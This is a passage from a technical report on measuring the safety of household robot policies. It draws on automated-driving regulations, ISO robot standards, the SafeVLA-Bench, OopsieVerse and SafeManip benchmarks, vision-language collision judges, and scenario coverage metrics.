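| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The formula is a very simple reference model. Its assumed delay of 0.1 s is far shorter than a human driver's; elsewhere the same regulation allows approaching traffic 1.5 s to react. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 s before cutting in, but it holds in all weather. Vehicles with standing passengers get more time because hard braking could throw the passengers to the floor. A robot carrying a full pan faces a similar trade-off, since stopping abruptly to avoid a person's hand could spill the contents onto the hand.

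In the motorway cut-in from the first section, the other car is 20 km/h slower and 15 m ahead, so the time to collision is 2.7 s. The threshold is 0.71 s, so a collision would be a clear failure. If the other car were 40 km/h slower and only 5 m ahead, the time to collision would be 0.45 s against a threshold of 1.18 s, and the regulation would not require the vehicle to avoid the collision. A tester who drew cases from the whole logical scenario and counted crashes would not separate these two kinds of collision.

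The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but left the footnote and the cut-in table unchanged. It added a stricter requirement that vehicles in automated valet parking, which may not exceed 30 km/h, avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path in the direction of driving. The manufacturer must also specify the smallest road user that the system can detect and react to, and testers place an object of that size behind bends, on ramps and in parking spaces. A household robot's maker could similarly specify the smallest hand that the robot can detect and react to.

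### From a limit on harm to a limit on behaviour

Waiting for people to get hurt is a slow and unacceptable way to test a rate limit. Developers can instead work back from the harm to the behaviour that leads to it, which is more frequent and can be counted without injuring anyone. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes the calculation used with ISO 21448:

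*A* = *R* × *P*(exposed) × *P*(not avoided) × *P*(severe)

*A* is the acceptable rate of the harm and *R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The probabilities are that someone is in danger when the behaviour occurs, that they fail to escape, and that the resulting harm is severe, each conditional on the previous steps. The developer solves for *R*, then works out how much testing would show that the true rate is no higher than this.

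Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer accepts at most one serious scald in ten million hours, and that the hazardous behaviour is swinging a hot kettle through the space in front of the counter. Someone is within reach 5% of the time, fails to move away in 20% of those cases, and is seriously scalded in 10% of the cases where they fail to move away. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.001, so the robot can be allowed to swing the kettle this way at most once in 10,000 hours.

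Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three times as long, or 30,000 hours of representative work, if the behaviour never occurs during the test. A test that counted scalds instead would take 30 million hours. The shorter test depends on the three probabilities being accurate. If someone is actually within reach half the time, the tolerable rate of the behaviour falls tenfold, and the robot that passed may be too dangerous.

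### Injury rates for the same chore

The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would be a poor limit for household robots. One million robots each working two hours a day would run for 730 million hours a year and, at that limit, kill 73 people a year. Comparing a robot's death rate with the existing one makes sense for driving, which is already dangerous, but folding laundry kills almost nobody. A household limit would have to cover burns, cuts and broken bones as well as deaths, probably with a separate figure for each level of severity, which ISO 21448 allows.

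Some of the data needed to set such limits already exist. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission collects injury records from a sample of hospital emergency departments, coded by the product involved, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys how long people spend cooking and cleaning. Dividing injuries by hours gives a rough injury rate per hour. This rate would miss burns treated at home, and a record that mentions a knife may not show whether the injured person was slicing bread or opening a parcel.

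Warehouses have better records of exposure. American employers log work injuries, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes rates per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. However, these rates cover the whole job, including back strains from lifting, a task that a robot could take over.

Two choices affect the limit a good deal. One is whether to count injuries per hour or per chore. If a robot takes three times as long as a person to wash up, the same hourly limit allows it three times as many injuries per load of dishes. For slow robots, a limit per chore seems fairer.

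The other choice is whose injuries to count. When someone is cut during cooking, it is usually the cook, and a robot that does the cooking removes that risk. If the criterion compares total injuries, the robot could therefore injure bystanders as often as cooks now injure themselves and still pass. A family with a toddler might reasonably want a separate limit for bystanders, based on how often a person cooking injures somebody else. That rate is lower and harder to extract from hospital records.

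### A careful person as the reference model

The cut-in formula could be adapted to a robot. For example, a robot might be moving a kettle at 0.3 m/s when someone puts a hand down in its path and leaves it there. If the robot can slow down at 2 m/s² without spilling, and reaches that deceleration at once, the formula's braking term is 0.075 s. An attentive person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. A model of that person could therefore stop the kettle in time if the hand appeared more than about 10 cm away.

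A policy that can take half a second to react, as π0.7 may if it finishes its current stretch of commands first, would need about 17 cm to stop. If the hand appeared between 10 and 17 cm away, the robot would hit it but the reference person would not, and the tester would record a failure. Reaction time matters far more for the kettle than for the car at 30 km/h, where braking accounts for most of the 0.94 s. A tester could therefore make the kettle standard much easier or harder by changing only the assumed reaction time.

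The formula fails when the hand keeps moving. A vehicle that cuts in is travelling the same way as the one behind, which only has to slow to the same speed. A hand reaching towards a kettle will touch it even if the robot stops immediately, so the robot would have to pull away or, better, not have carried the kettle there. Careful people rely heavily on this kind of foresight when they wait for a child to pass, turn a pan handle inwards or warn that something is hot.

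Decades of laboratory measurements of reaction times and reaching movements are enough to model someone who stops or withdraws. To model foresight, researchers would need recordings of people doing chores around others, including the near misses. Waymo could fit its model driver to human driving data, but there is no comparable collection of ordinary near misses in homes for fitting a model cook.

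### What robot standards require

Existing machine limits are the easiest of the three to apply, because they restrict what the robot can physically do whatever its policy outputs. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the new edition of ISO 10218, ISO's industrial robot standard, published in February 2025, divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts weighing no more than 10 kg, cannot exceed 250 mm/s and cannot press with more than 50 N. All other robots are Class II. If the base moves, its mass counts too, so most mobile robots will be in Class II.

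The standard then sets requirements for safety functions, such as a protective stop. Engineers grade the reliability of these functions by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). Class I robots need at least level *b*. For Class II, one way to comply is level *d* with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours.

For complete installations, IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists default levels of *c* for the emergency stop and *d* for both the protective stop and the function that keeps the robot's reduced speed at or below 250 mm/s. Designers can depart from these defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

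The hourly figure resembles a rate limit like those in ISO 34502, but it counts only failures of the safety function. A VLA can hold out a knife blade-first at well under 250 mm/s without any such failure. The limits do make part of the evaluation easier, because if a reliable function caps the arm's speed, the evaluator doesn't have to prove that the policy will never command a higher speed. Hot, sharp and poisonous objects still need their own criterion.

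ISO 10218 doesn't apply to household robots in any case. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots to which the public has access. The other main standards and drafts cover different machines and places:

| Standard | Robots covered | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; service robots in the new edition | 2014 edition current; new edition awaiting final approval |
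| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Committee draft |
| IEC 63682 | Robots for household and similar use | Draft |

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three types of personal care robot, including mobile servants (ISO, 2014). Its replacement extends to service robots in homes and businesses. The 2024 draft includes robots with several intended uses if at least one falls within the scope (ISO, 2024), which would suit a general-purpose machine. It has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, which includes a part on verification and validation. The draft also bases the required performance of the control system on the severity of harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. These are close to the quantities in the kettle calculation, so a developer could use much of the same analysis for both.

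The ISO 25785-1 draft covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. An emergency stop that cuts power to a walking robot may therefore make it fall on somebody. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. BSI's January 2026 draft, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use*, also covers robots in homes.

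European buyers will need to settle safety questions before the standards are complete, because the new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 regardless. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a guide for *Robot Magazine* examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, and that none had been published when the guide was written. The same humanoid may also fall under different standards on a production line and in a service role, so the guide advises companies to define where the robot will work, what it will do and whom it will meet before they talk to a manufacturer.

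## Deciding what counts as harm

The kettle calculation started from a harm, a serious scald, and worked back to a behaviour that a tester could count. Most robot benchmarks skip that step and count collisions. Even if a tester excludes contacts that the task requires, the count doesn't measure how much harm the others do. If a robot putting a mug in a cupboard hits the door frame with its elbow, the count goes up by one whether the collision leaves a faint scrape or breaks a hinge.

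A stricter definition of collision doesn't solve this. SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, includes a yes-or-no flag that turns on when the arm touches furniture with as little as half a newton of force. They leave the flag out of their scores because, in scenes with a lot of contact, it is on too often to distinguish one policy from another. The scores instead measure how hard the robot presses, how far it moves things and how it holds them.

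### The eight constraints of SafeVLA-Bench

SafeVLA-Bench tests policies on the ordinary tasks in LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, an enlarged version of RoboCasa, without adding new scenes. Software records forces, positions and joint torques during each task, and a separate program then checks the recordings against eight constraints. Because the tasks stay the same, the success rates remain comparable with those other researchers publish.

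| Constraint | Limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Force between arm or gripper and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Highest force in any recorded contact | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066 |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm | Boundary between touching and pushing |
| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° | Cautious sign of a spill |
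| Downward slip of an object in the gripper | 2 cm | Sign of a failing grasp before a drop |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m | Rating of the larger joints of the Franka Panda arm |
| Contact of the arm with itself | None | Shape of the robot |

A bystander here is an object the task does not involve, such as a salt shaker near the target. The simulated scenes contain no people.

Fan and colleagues write each constraint in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. For the highest contact force *F*, the constraint is

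always (*F*(*t*) < 200 N),

and the program also computes the smallest margin during the episode:

ρ = minₜ (200 N − *F*(*t*)).

If the limit on contact force is 200 N and the hardest contact reaches 180 N, the margin is 20 N. If the hardest contact reaches 300 N, the margin is −100 N and the robot has broken the constraint. An episode counts as safe if no constraint that applies to the task has a negative margin.

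### When a constraint applies

Some tasks require the robot to break one of these limits. For example, it has to tilt a wine bottle by about 60° to slide it into a rack, so a 15° limit would count every success as a violation. Fan and colleagues give each task a set of tags and specify which tags each constraint requires and which rule it out. The tag "non-spillable", for an empty bowl or a sealed carton, switches off the tilt limit. The limits on moving other objects and on pressing against furniture don't apply to tasks that involve opening a drawer, since the robot has to pull the drawer.

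Seven task templates supply most of the tags for all 58 tasks, and no task has exceptions of its own. On average, about five of the eight constraints apply to a task. The rules are the same for every policy, so nobody can excuse a violation after seeing which policy caused it.

This scheme's weakness is that a tag applies to the whole episode. In one LIBERO task, the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. Because the door has to move, the limit on moving bystander objects is off from the start, so the robot could push a glass across the table on its way to the microwave without violating the limit. To catch this, a tester would have to switch constraints on and off by phase of the task.

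### From violation to severity

A contact of 201 N and one of 500 N both break the 200 N limit. To separate them, Fan and colleagues compute a Violation Severity Index. For a measured value *x*, a limit τ and a "severe anchor" *s*, which marks a clearly serious violation, the depth of the violation is

*d* = min(1, max(0, *x* − τ) / (*s* − τ)).

The severe anchor for contact force is 400 N. A contact of 300 N therefore has a depth of (300 − 200) / (400 − 200) = 0.5. The depth is 0.005 at 201 N and 1 at 400 N or more. If the arm touches itself, the depth is always 1.

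An episode's score is the depth of its worst violation, so a robot that shoves ten objects scores no higher than one that shoves a single object equally far. A policy's index is its average score over all episodes, with safe ones scoring zero. On LIBERO, for example, π0.5 has an index of 0.147 and breaks a constraint in 22.4% of episodes, so the worst violation in those episodes has an average depth of about 0.66.

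The anchors for moving a bystander object and for tilt are also twice their limits, so pushing a salt shaker 7.5 mm and tilting a cup by 22.5° each score 0.5. Few people would consider either as bad as a 300 N blow. Fan and colleagues say the anchors do not mark equal amounts of harm across constraints, and the index is best read as distance past a limit. A true severity scale would need a common unit of harm, such as the estimated injury risk that Waymo uses for simulated crashes.

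### Successful but unsafe

Fan and colleagues tested 24 policies, 18 on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, with three on both. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies completed more than 90% of their tasks but broke at least one constraint in 18–28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of successful episodes contained a violation.

The ranking depends heavily on the measure, as five of the nine RoboCasa-365 policies show:

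| Policy | Success | Safe episodes | Successful but unsafe | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 24.0% | 0.222 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 0.268 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 0.195 |
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 |

Among all nine, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds most often, RLDX-1 has the most safe episodes and π0.5 the mildest violations. π0 has the fewest unsafe successes, but mainly because it has few successes of any kind, and its violations are the most severe. (Xiaomi-Robotics-1 started from different random states than the other four, so small gaps between it and them mean little.)

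The percentages also depend on the force limit Fan and colleagues chose. Raising it from 100 N to 500 N would reduce the share of RoboCasa-365 episodes counted as unsafe from 74% to 23%. They found that moderate changes to the limits mostly preserve the rankings, but with a force limit of 500 N, none of the five task suites kept the same policy as the sole safest. A buyer choosing the safest model would therefore want to know the limit before trusting the ranking.

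Some violations may be due more to the task than to the policy. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a constraint. The policies may all handle drawers poorly, or the task may be impossible in that simulator without exceeding a limit. Fan and colleagues leave open whether to relax the constraint. No policy ever exceeded the torque limit or let an object slip by 2 cm where that constraint applied, so in practice the results depend on six constraints.

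### Where the 200 N comes from

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, limits the force and pressure of a robot's contact with each region of the body. For contact that traps or presses on someone, the limits include 65 N for the face, 140 N for the hand and chest, and 220 N for the thigh. For a brief blow, after which the person can recoil, most of the limits double.

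The pressure limits come from experiments in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a blunt probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adult volunteers and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The force limits draw on a literature review and aim to keep contact below the force that would cause a minor injury such as a bruise. Neither source covers toddlers, and the limits assume blunt contact, so they would not make it safe to touch someone with a knife at 100 N.

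Fan and colleagues use a single figure of 200 N, which falls between the limits for sustained contact and a brief blow to the hand. They also apply it to contact with furniture and objects, which the specification was not meant to cover. A wine glass may break under much less than 200 N, and a solid worktop can take far more. The severe anchor of 400 N uses the specification's factor of two between sustained and brief contact, which was also meant for human bodies.

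For these reasons, Fan and colleagues call their thresholds proxies and not certification limits. Another reason is that the simulator computes contact forces once per time step, which smooths out short, sharp peaks, so some of the recorded forces reflect the software as much as the impact. This matters because most force violations are very short. In a typical violating LIBERO episode, the force stayed above 200 N for a single control step of 50 ms. They therefore rescored the episodes, counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps. That removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. The fifteen most successful LIBERO policies were still unsafe in 10–22% of episodes, so one-step spikes explain only part of the gap between success and safety.

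They also tried adding a ninth constraint, on twisting loads such as those from prying at a drawer. It took about 35 lines of code and data, and the program applied it along with the existing constraints to 600 recorded episodes in 1.3 seconds. But they left it out of the scores because they had no good source for the limit. The arm's joint rating does not apply to a twisting load on its body. Justifying the limit in a safety rule now takes more work than writing the rule.

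### Scoring damage instead of force

One way round a universal force limit is to give each object its own. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, add a "health" value to every object in the simulator and to the robot, starting at 100 and falling as damage accumulates. Mechanical damage in each time step is

*d* = Λ × max(α*F*∥ + β*F*⊥ − *E*, 0).

*F*∥ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a knock or a drop. *F*⊥ is the rest of the force, as when the gripper squeezes something that cannot move. α and β weight the two forces, *E* is the load the object can bear, and Λ is how fast damage builds up above that load. Suppose both weights are 1 and an egg can bear 10 N, losing half a point of health per step for each newton above that. A steady squeeze of 14 N removes 2 points per step, so the egg's health falls from 100 to 94 after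 three steps.

Similar formulas cover heat, cold and liquids, so they count water damage to a laptop, which a force limit would miss. A task counts as safely completed only if the health of every object stays above 95. Nvidia's GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of episodes but did so safely in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of episodes but did so safely in only 8%.

Safe completion leaves out what happens in failed episodes. GR00T moved an item from the counter to the microwave in 20% of episodes, and all of those were safe. Yet the average health in the scene across all episodes was 29 out of 100, so most of the damage must have happened in the failed episodes.

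Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate real damage and that users have to set the values for each object by hand. A tester could therefore make a robot appear safer by setting every glass to be a little tougher. Still, there is some evidence that the scores track real damage. For two tasks, shelving a cereal box and pouring water, Balaji and colleagues trained one set of policies on demonstrations by people who could not see the health scores, and another on a collection from which they had removed the damaging demonstrations. On a real arm, unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop, fell from 75% of trials with the first set to 15% with the second, though each method had only 20 trials. The formulas do not cover injury to people.

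### Rules about time and order

Other harms depend on what happened earlier. Touching a clean bowl is harmless unless the gripper has just handled raw chicken, and letting go of a plate is fine once it is fully on the shelf. *MANIGUARD* (2026) criticises the LIBERO-based safety tests for mostly checking one moment at a time, which makes it hard to express rules like these.

In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write safety rules in a form of temporal logic and check recordings from RoboCasa-365 and LIBERO against them. Their ten rule templates include keeping a grasp stable until release, not reaching into a half-open drawer and not touching clean things after raw food. Software turns these templates into 20 specific rules with time windows, such as requiring an object to come to rest within five seconds of leaving the gripper.

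The contact rule lists what the robot may touch, such as the object it is handling, the cupboard it is opening and the surface where it is putting something down. Touching anything else for more than a second is a violation, however gentle the contact. The rule has no force limit, so a hard blow that lasts a tenth of a second does not break it.

The three benchmarks can therefore disagree completely about the same event:

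| Event | SafeVLA-Bench | OopsieVerse | SafeManip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a cupboard it should not touch at 300 N for 50 ms | Violation, depth 0.5 | Damage if the cupboard's limit is lower | No contact violation |
| Arm leans on the same cupboard at 10 N for two seconds | No violation | Probably no damage | Violation |
| Robot pours water onto a laptop instead of into a cup | No direct measure | Fluid damage | Violation, because the water missed its container |
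| Gripper handles raw meat, then a clean bowl | No violation | No damage | Violation |

SafeManip, by Huang and colleagues, also differs in counting violations per triggered event, meaning each time a rule comes into play, such as at the start of a grasp. A policy that fumbles one grasp in ten gets the same rate whether it attempts ten grasps or a hundred. This largely removes a hesitant robot's advantage when testers count violations per episode.

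One comparison of three ways of training GR00T N1.5 measured violations per triggered event. The success rate rose from 17.8% with the worst method to 54.7% with the best, but violations stayed at about 0.05 per event. The better-trained robots held objects more steadily but were worse at getting things into their containers, and these changes roughly cancelled out. At a constant rate per event, a robot working all day in a household will cause more violations as it gets more done.

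Huang and colleagues tested the rules on recordings of people steering the robots. On RoboCasa-365, the software flagged 0.73% of the cases it checked, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A reviewer then looked at all 81 violations flagged in the human recordings from both simulators and agreed with every one, which is good evidence that the rules raise few false alarms. It is much less clear how many violations the rules miss, because the reviewer checked only 19 of the cases that had passed.

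### Harm that comes later or depends on context

All of these scores cover only what happens before the episode ends. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out much of the harm a general-purpose robot can do. Their examples include leaving a piece of plastic on a stove and handing uncut blueberries to an infant. The robot doesn't hit, drop or spill anything in either case. The plastic melts when somebody turns on the burner, perhaps the next morning, and the blueberry is dangerous because a one-year-old may choke on it, though an older child could eat it without trouble.

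Robot engineers have traditionally defined safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, such as a robot's arm overlapping with a person. This definition misses the danger of handing a blueberry to the wrong person, because the positions and forces are the same whoever receives it. Sinha and colleagues place harms on a spectrum according to how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. A punch causes immediate harm and takes little context to judge. Much more context is needed to judge a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia because someone asked for a clean kitchen.

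A test can cover some delayed harms by scoring the dangerous situation instead of waiting for the injury. SafeManip's rule on raw food scores contact with the bowl, which happens during the episode, because food poisoning would come hours later. This approach requires a detailed benchmark. The simulator has no way to wash the gripper, and many tasks begin with raw food already touching boards and plates, so Huang and colleagues attribute most violations of the rule to the benchmark rather than the policies.

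But a rule can only cover a hazard that somebody has thought of, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every hazard that depends on context. Neither a collision count of zero nor a perfect score on SafeVLA-Bench therefore shows that the robot kept the plastic off the stove.

There are still good reasons to measure contact. Force has a unit, so two laboratories with calibrated sensors should get the same number from the same blow. A force limit also covers unforeseen blows, whatever their cause, while a rule about blueberries covers only that one hazard. Sinha and colleagues themselves credit the clear definition of physical safety with decades of progress on methods that give strong assurances. Contextual judgements are harder to compare, because two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a three-year-old can have whole blueberries.

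One reason to report contact forces and contextual hazards separately is that averaging them into one index would let low forces offset a hazard such as a melted chopping board. If a laboratory publishes the measured forces, a buyer can apply a limit of 100 N or 500 N as the setting requires. Contextual hazards are better suited to a list of named situations, each with its own pass mark.

### Who does the judging

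In a simulator, software can read every position and contact force. Real robots rarely provide this information. Fan and colleagues ran a small trial on a low-cost SO-101 arm that had no usable force or torque sensing, and they could score only two of the eight constraints. One of the researchers watched the videos and judged by eye whether an object had slipped or a bystander object had moved. Four of the 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

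Nobody can watch thousands of hours of video this way, so researchers have considered giving the job to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests how well these models do it. Its benchmark, TouchSafeBench, uses simulated indoor scenes in which a mobile robot follows a person or moves objects near one. The model sees images from three moments and decides whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. The simulator provides the correct answer.

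Wang and colleagues score the answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. For each class, F1 combines the share of real cases that a judge finds with the share of its calls that are correct.

| Task, with each model's best images | Best model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the current state | 56.2% (GPT-5.5) | 74.1% |
| Warning of a collision about to happen | 51.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 75.3% |

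The models also raised far too many false alarms. With all the camera views, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of the clips in which the robot and the person came close without touching, compared with 22% for the expert. If an evaluator used such a model to count near-collisions, most of the count would be errors. The models were worst at detecting contact with furniture and walls, which they identified only about a fifth of the time on average. When the robot was about to hit something in its surroundings, they often predicted a collision with the person in the picture instead.

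These results come from three models available by May 2026, and newer ones may do better. The single expert saw only some of the clips in each condition. The scenes show a robot moving around a room, which is easier to film than a gripper working among cups.

Even the expert was often wrong, in large part because of what the cameras missed. With only the views from the robot's arm and the person's head, the expert's F1 for contact with the surroundings was 34%, and GPT-5.5's was 35%. No camera showed the whole robot, and a light touch left no visible trace. Adding two external cameras raised the expert's score to 60% but GPT-5.5's to only 43%. Practice may account for some of the expert's gain, because the expert did those clips last. An evaluator who relies on video therefore has to test the judge and the camera positions together, on episodes where force sensors have already recorded which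 contacts took place.

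## Describing the operating conditions and measuring coverage

π0.5 collided far more often in SafeLIBERO than in LIBERO-Safety. To tell which benchmark is closer to what a household would experience, an evaluator has to describe the conditions in that household and check how many of them the tests included. Developers of automated vehicles do the first by writing an operational design domain (ODD) and the second by measuring coverage, which is the share of a defined set of conditions or scenario types that the tests include. The standards help only so far. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, complain that ISO 21448 gives too little detail on how to select scenarios for testing.

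### An operating domain for a kitchen robot

Engineers working on automated driving often describe operating conditions in layers. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, uses a model with six layers: the road, traffic signs and rules, temporary changes to either, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. Most of these have a household counterpart. For example, counters and floors take the place of the road, and a chair left in the way is a temporary change.

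The layers don't include the task, which matters little for a car because it is always driving. Even for cars, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, object that an ODD describes where a system may operate but not what it must be able to do there. They list 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes or docking at a loading bay, and combine them with the conditions in the ODD to produce families of scenarios. Each test needs a behaviour, its conditions and a way to judge the result, for example a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. They offer the list only as an illustration, but a robot tester could use the same scheme. One test might be "pass a knife to an adult in dim light, with the blade pointing away from the adult throughout".

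A general-purpose robot's domain needs at least seven parts. These entries are invented, for a cautious first product:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Fetching, putting away, wiping, loading the dishwasher; no cooking |
| Objects | Rigid items up to 1.5 kg, including glasses; no knives, nothing hotter than 50 °C |
| Layout | Counters 85–95 cm high, level floor, at least 90 cm of free space |
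| Lighting | 100–2,000 lux at the counter |
| People and pets | Up to three adults; the robot stops if a child or an animal enters |
| Wording | Spoken or typed English, including vague requests |
| Robot body | One named arm, gripper and set of cameras, at one speed setting |

Two people looking at the same kitchen should be able to agree whether it falls inside the domain. "Normal lighting" is too vague for that, but a range in lux can be checked with a cheap meter. The robot also has to recognise some of the limits, since excluding children from the domain doesn't protect them if the robot can't detect a child walking in.

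The description should cover how parameters depend on each other as well as their ranges. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) separates the list of parameters and their ranges from the relations between them, such as how a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. In a kitchen, the weight an arm can hold depends on how far it is reaching, and an open dishwasher door reduces the free floor space. An evaluator who ignores these relations will count impossible combinations and may overlook awkward but possible ones.

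### 1.2 million combinations

Suppose an evaluator lists 20 tasks, 50 objects, 10 layouts, 5 kinds of lighting, 4 kinds of human presence and 6 ways of wording each instruction, for a single robot body. The number of combinations, or cells, is

20 × 50 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 1,200,000.

At two minutes per test, one robot running nonstop would need 40,000 hours, or more than four and a half years, to try each cell once. Some cells make no sense, such as folding an egg, but removing half of them would still leave 600,000.

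Software testers handle this problem with combinatorial testing, which replaces the full set of combinations with a smaller set of tests in which every combination of *N* values appears at least once. In pairwise testing (*N* = 2), every task has to appear with every object, every object with every kind of lighting, and so on. The example has 2,974 such pairs. Each test covers 15 of them, one for every pair of factors, but only one of the 15 is a task-object pair. There are 20 × 50 = 1,000 task-object pairs, so the evaluator needs at least 1,000 tests, or about 33 hours of robot time. Testing three robot bodies instead of one would triple the number of cells but leave this minimum unchanged.

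Pairwise testing can miss harm that depends on three conditions at once. In a set of exactly 1,000 tests, each task appears with each object once, so each pairing is tested with only one of the four kinds of human presence. Suppose a robot carries kettles safely when no child is near, and carries other things safely around children, but scalds a child when it carries a kettle past one. The tests will include every pair of these conditions (carrying, a kettle and a child nearby), but if the evaluator assigned the kinds of human presence at random, there is only a one in four chance that a test combines all three. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 20 × 50 × 10 = 10,000 tests. Zhang and colleagues' review gives a similar example from driving, in which the danger to a pedestrian crossing in the evening depends on the car's speed, the visibility and the distance between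 them.

The method also needs discrete values, so the evaluator has to divide continuous quantities into steps. A robot that reacts safely to a hand starting 15 cm or 40 cm away may still hit one that starts at 25 cm. A single run of each test may also miss a failure that happens one time in five.

Even so, pairwise testing would improve on how LIBERO-Safety (Cui et al.) varied conditions. It changed one at a time, so its results don't show what happens when the table is rearranged and the image is also noisy.

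### Tags, categories and the missing quarter

A coverage figure shows how far a set of scenarios fills the cells that the evaluator cares about. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, sort scenarios into categories, such as a cut-in, and attach tags for relevant conditions, such as a vehicle alongside on the left. Their tag-based coverage is

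Coverage(*n*) = 1 / (*n* × |𝓛| × |𝓒|) × Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)),

summed over every tag *L* and every category *C*. |𝓛| and |𝓒| are the numbers of tags and categories, *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* that carry tag *L*, and *n* is the number wanted in each cell. The minimum stops a crowded cell from making up for an empty one.

De Gelder and colleagues wrote the formula for scenarios found in driving data, but it works equally well for tests. Suppose an evaluator wants 10 tests in each of 12 kitchen cells and has run the following:

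| | Adult present | Child present | Dim light | Crowded counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying hot liquid | 40 | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| Passing a knife | 25 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Loading the dishwasher | 60 | 5 | 22 | 35 |

Eight cells are full, two are half full and two are empty, so coverage is (8 × 10 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 0) / 120 = 75%. Another thousand dishwasher tests with an adult present would leave coverage at 75%, while ten tests of passing a knife in dim light would raise it to 83%. But the formula gives every cell the same weight, so ten tests of passing a knife near a child would raise coverage by the same amount, although most people would want those tests done first. The table is therefore more useful to a buyer than the percentage.

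De Gelder and colleagues tried their measures on highD, a dataset of traffic that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one, extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, and used 18 tags. Each of the 180 cells held at least 10 scenarios, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. For *n* = 100, their counts give about 97%. Much of the shortfall comes from lane changes during which another vehicle also changed lanes. Testers would want plenty of examples of these situations, but each of these cells holds only 12 to 32. The tags describe only the vehicles and their movements, so the 100% does not measure coverage of rain or darkness.

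De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time fell into at least one category. In the rest, there was either no other vehicle or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise coverage to 100%, so the gap may be mostly harmless empty road, but someone would have to check the recordings to find out. They point out that a single category called "driving on a motorway" would also reach 100%, but could leave out important details of what the other vehicles did.

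Running the same check on recordings from homes could help robot testers find moments that nobody had thought to name, such as someone sitting on the floor to reach the back of a cupboard while the robot works above them.

High coverage can also go with terrible results, because the formula counts a test whether the robot passes or fails. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, suggest a stricter ratio:

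*r* = (different tests verified safe) / (minimum number of tests the ODD requires).

A robot that failed every test near a child would get no credit for those tests. Using the ratio means assuming that each test represents a small region of similar conditions, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not yet agreed on how large that region is. It may be very small for a learned policy, because moving a glass a few centimetres or changing a word in the instruction can change what the robot does.

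### Three meanings of coverage

Two evaluators can both report high coverage and mean different things. Zhang and colleagues' review separates three meanings:

1. how thoroughly the tests explore a given space of scenarios;
2. what share of all the critical scenarios in that space the tests find;
3. what share of the system's critical functional insufficiencies, and of the conditions that trigger them, the tests reveal across the ODD.

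The tag-based formula and pairwise testing measure coverage in the first sense. The third sense is the most important for safety, but the review found neither an explicit measure of it nor an explicit ODD definition in any of the 86 papers.

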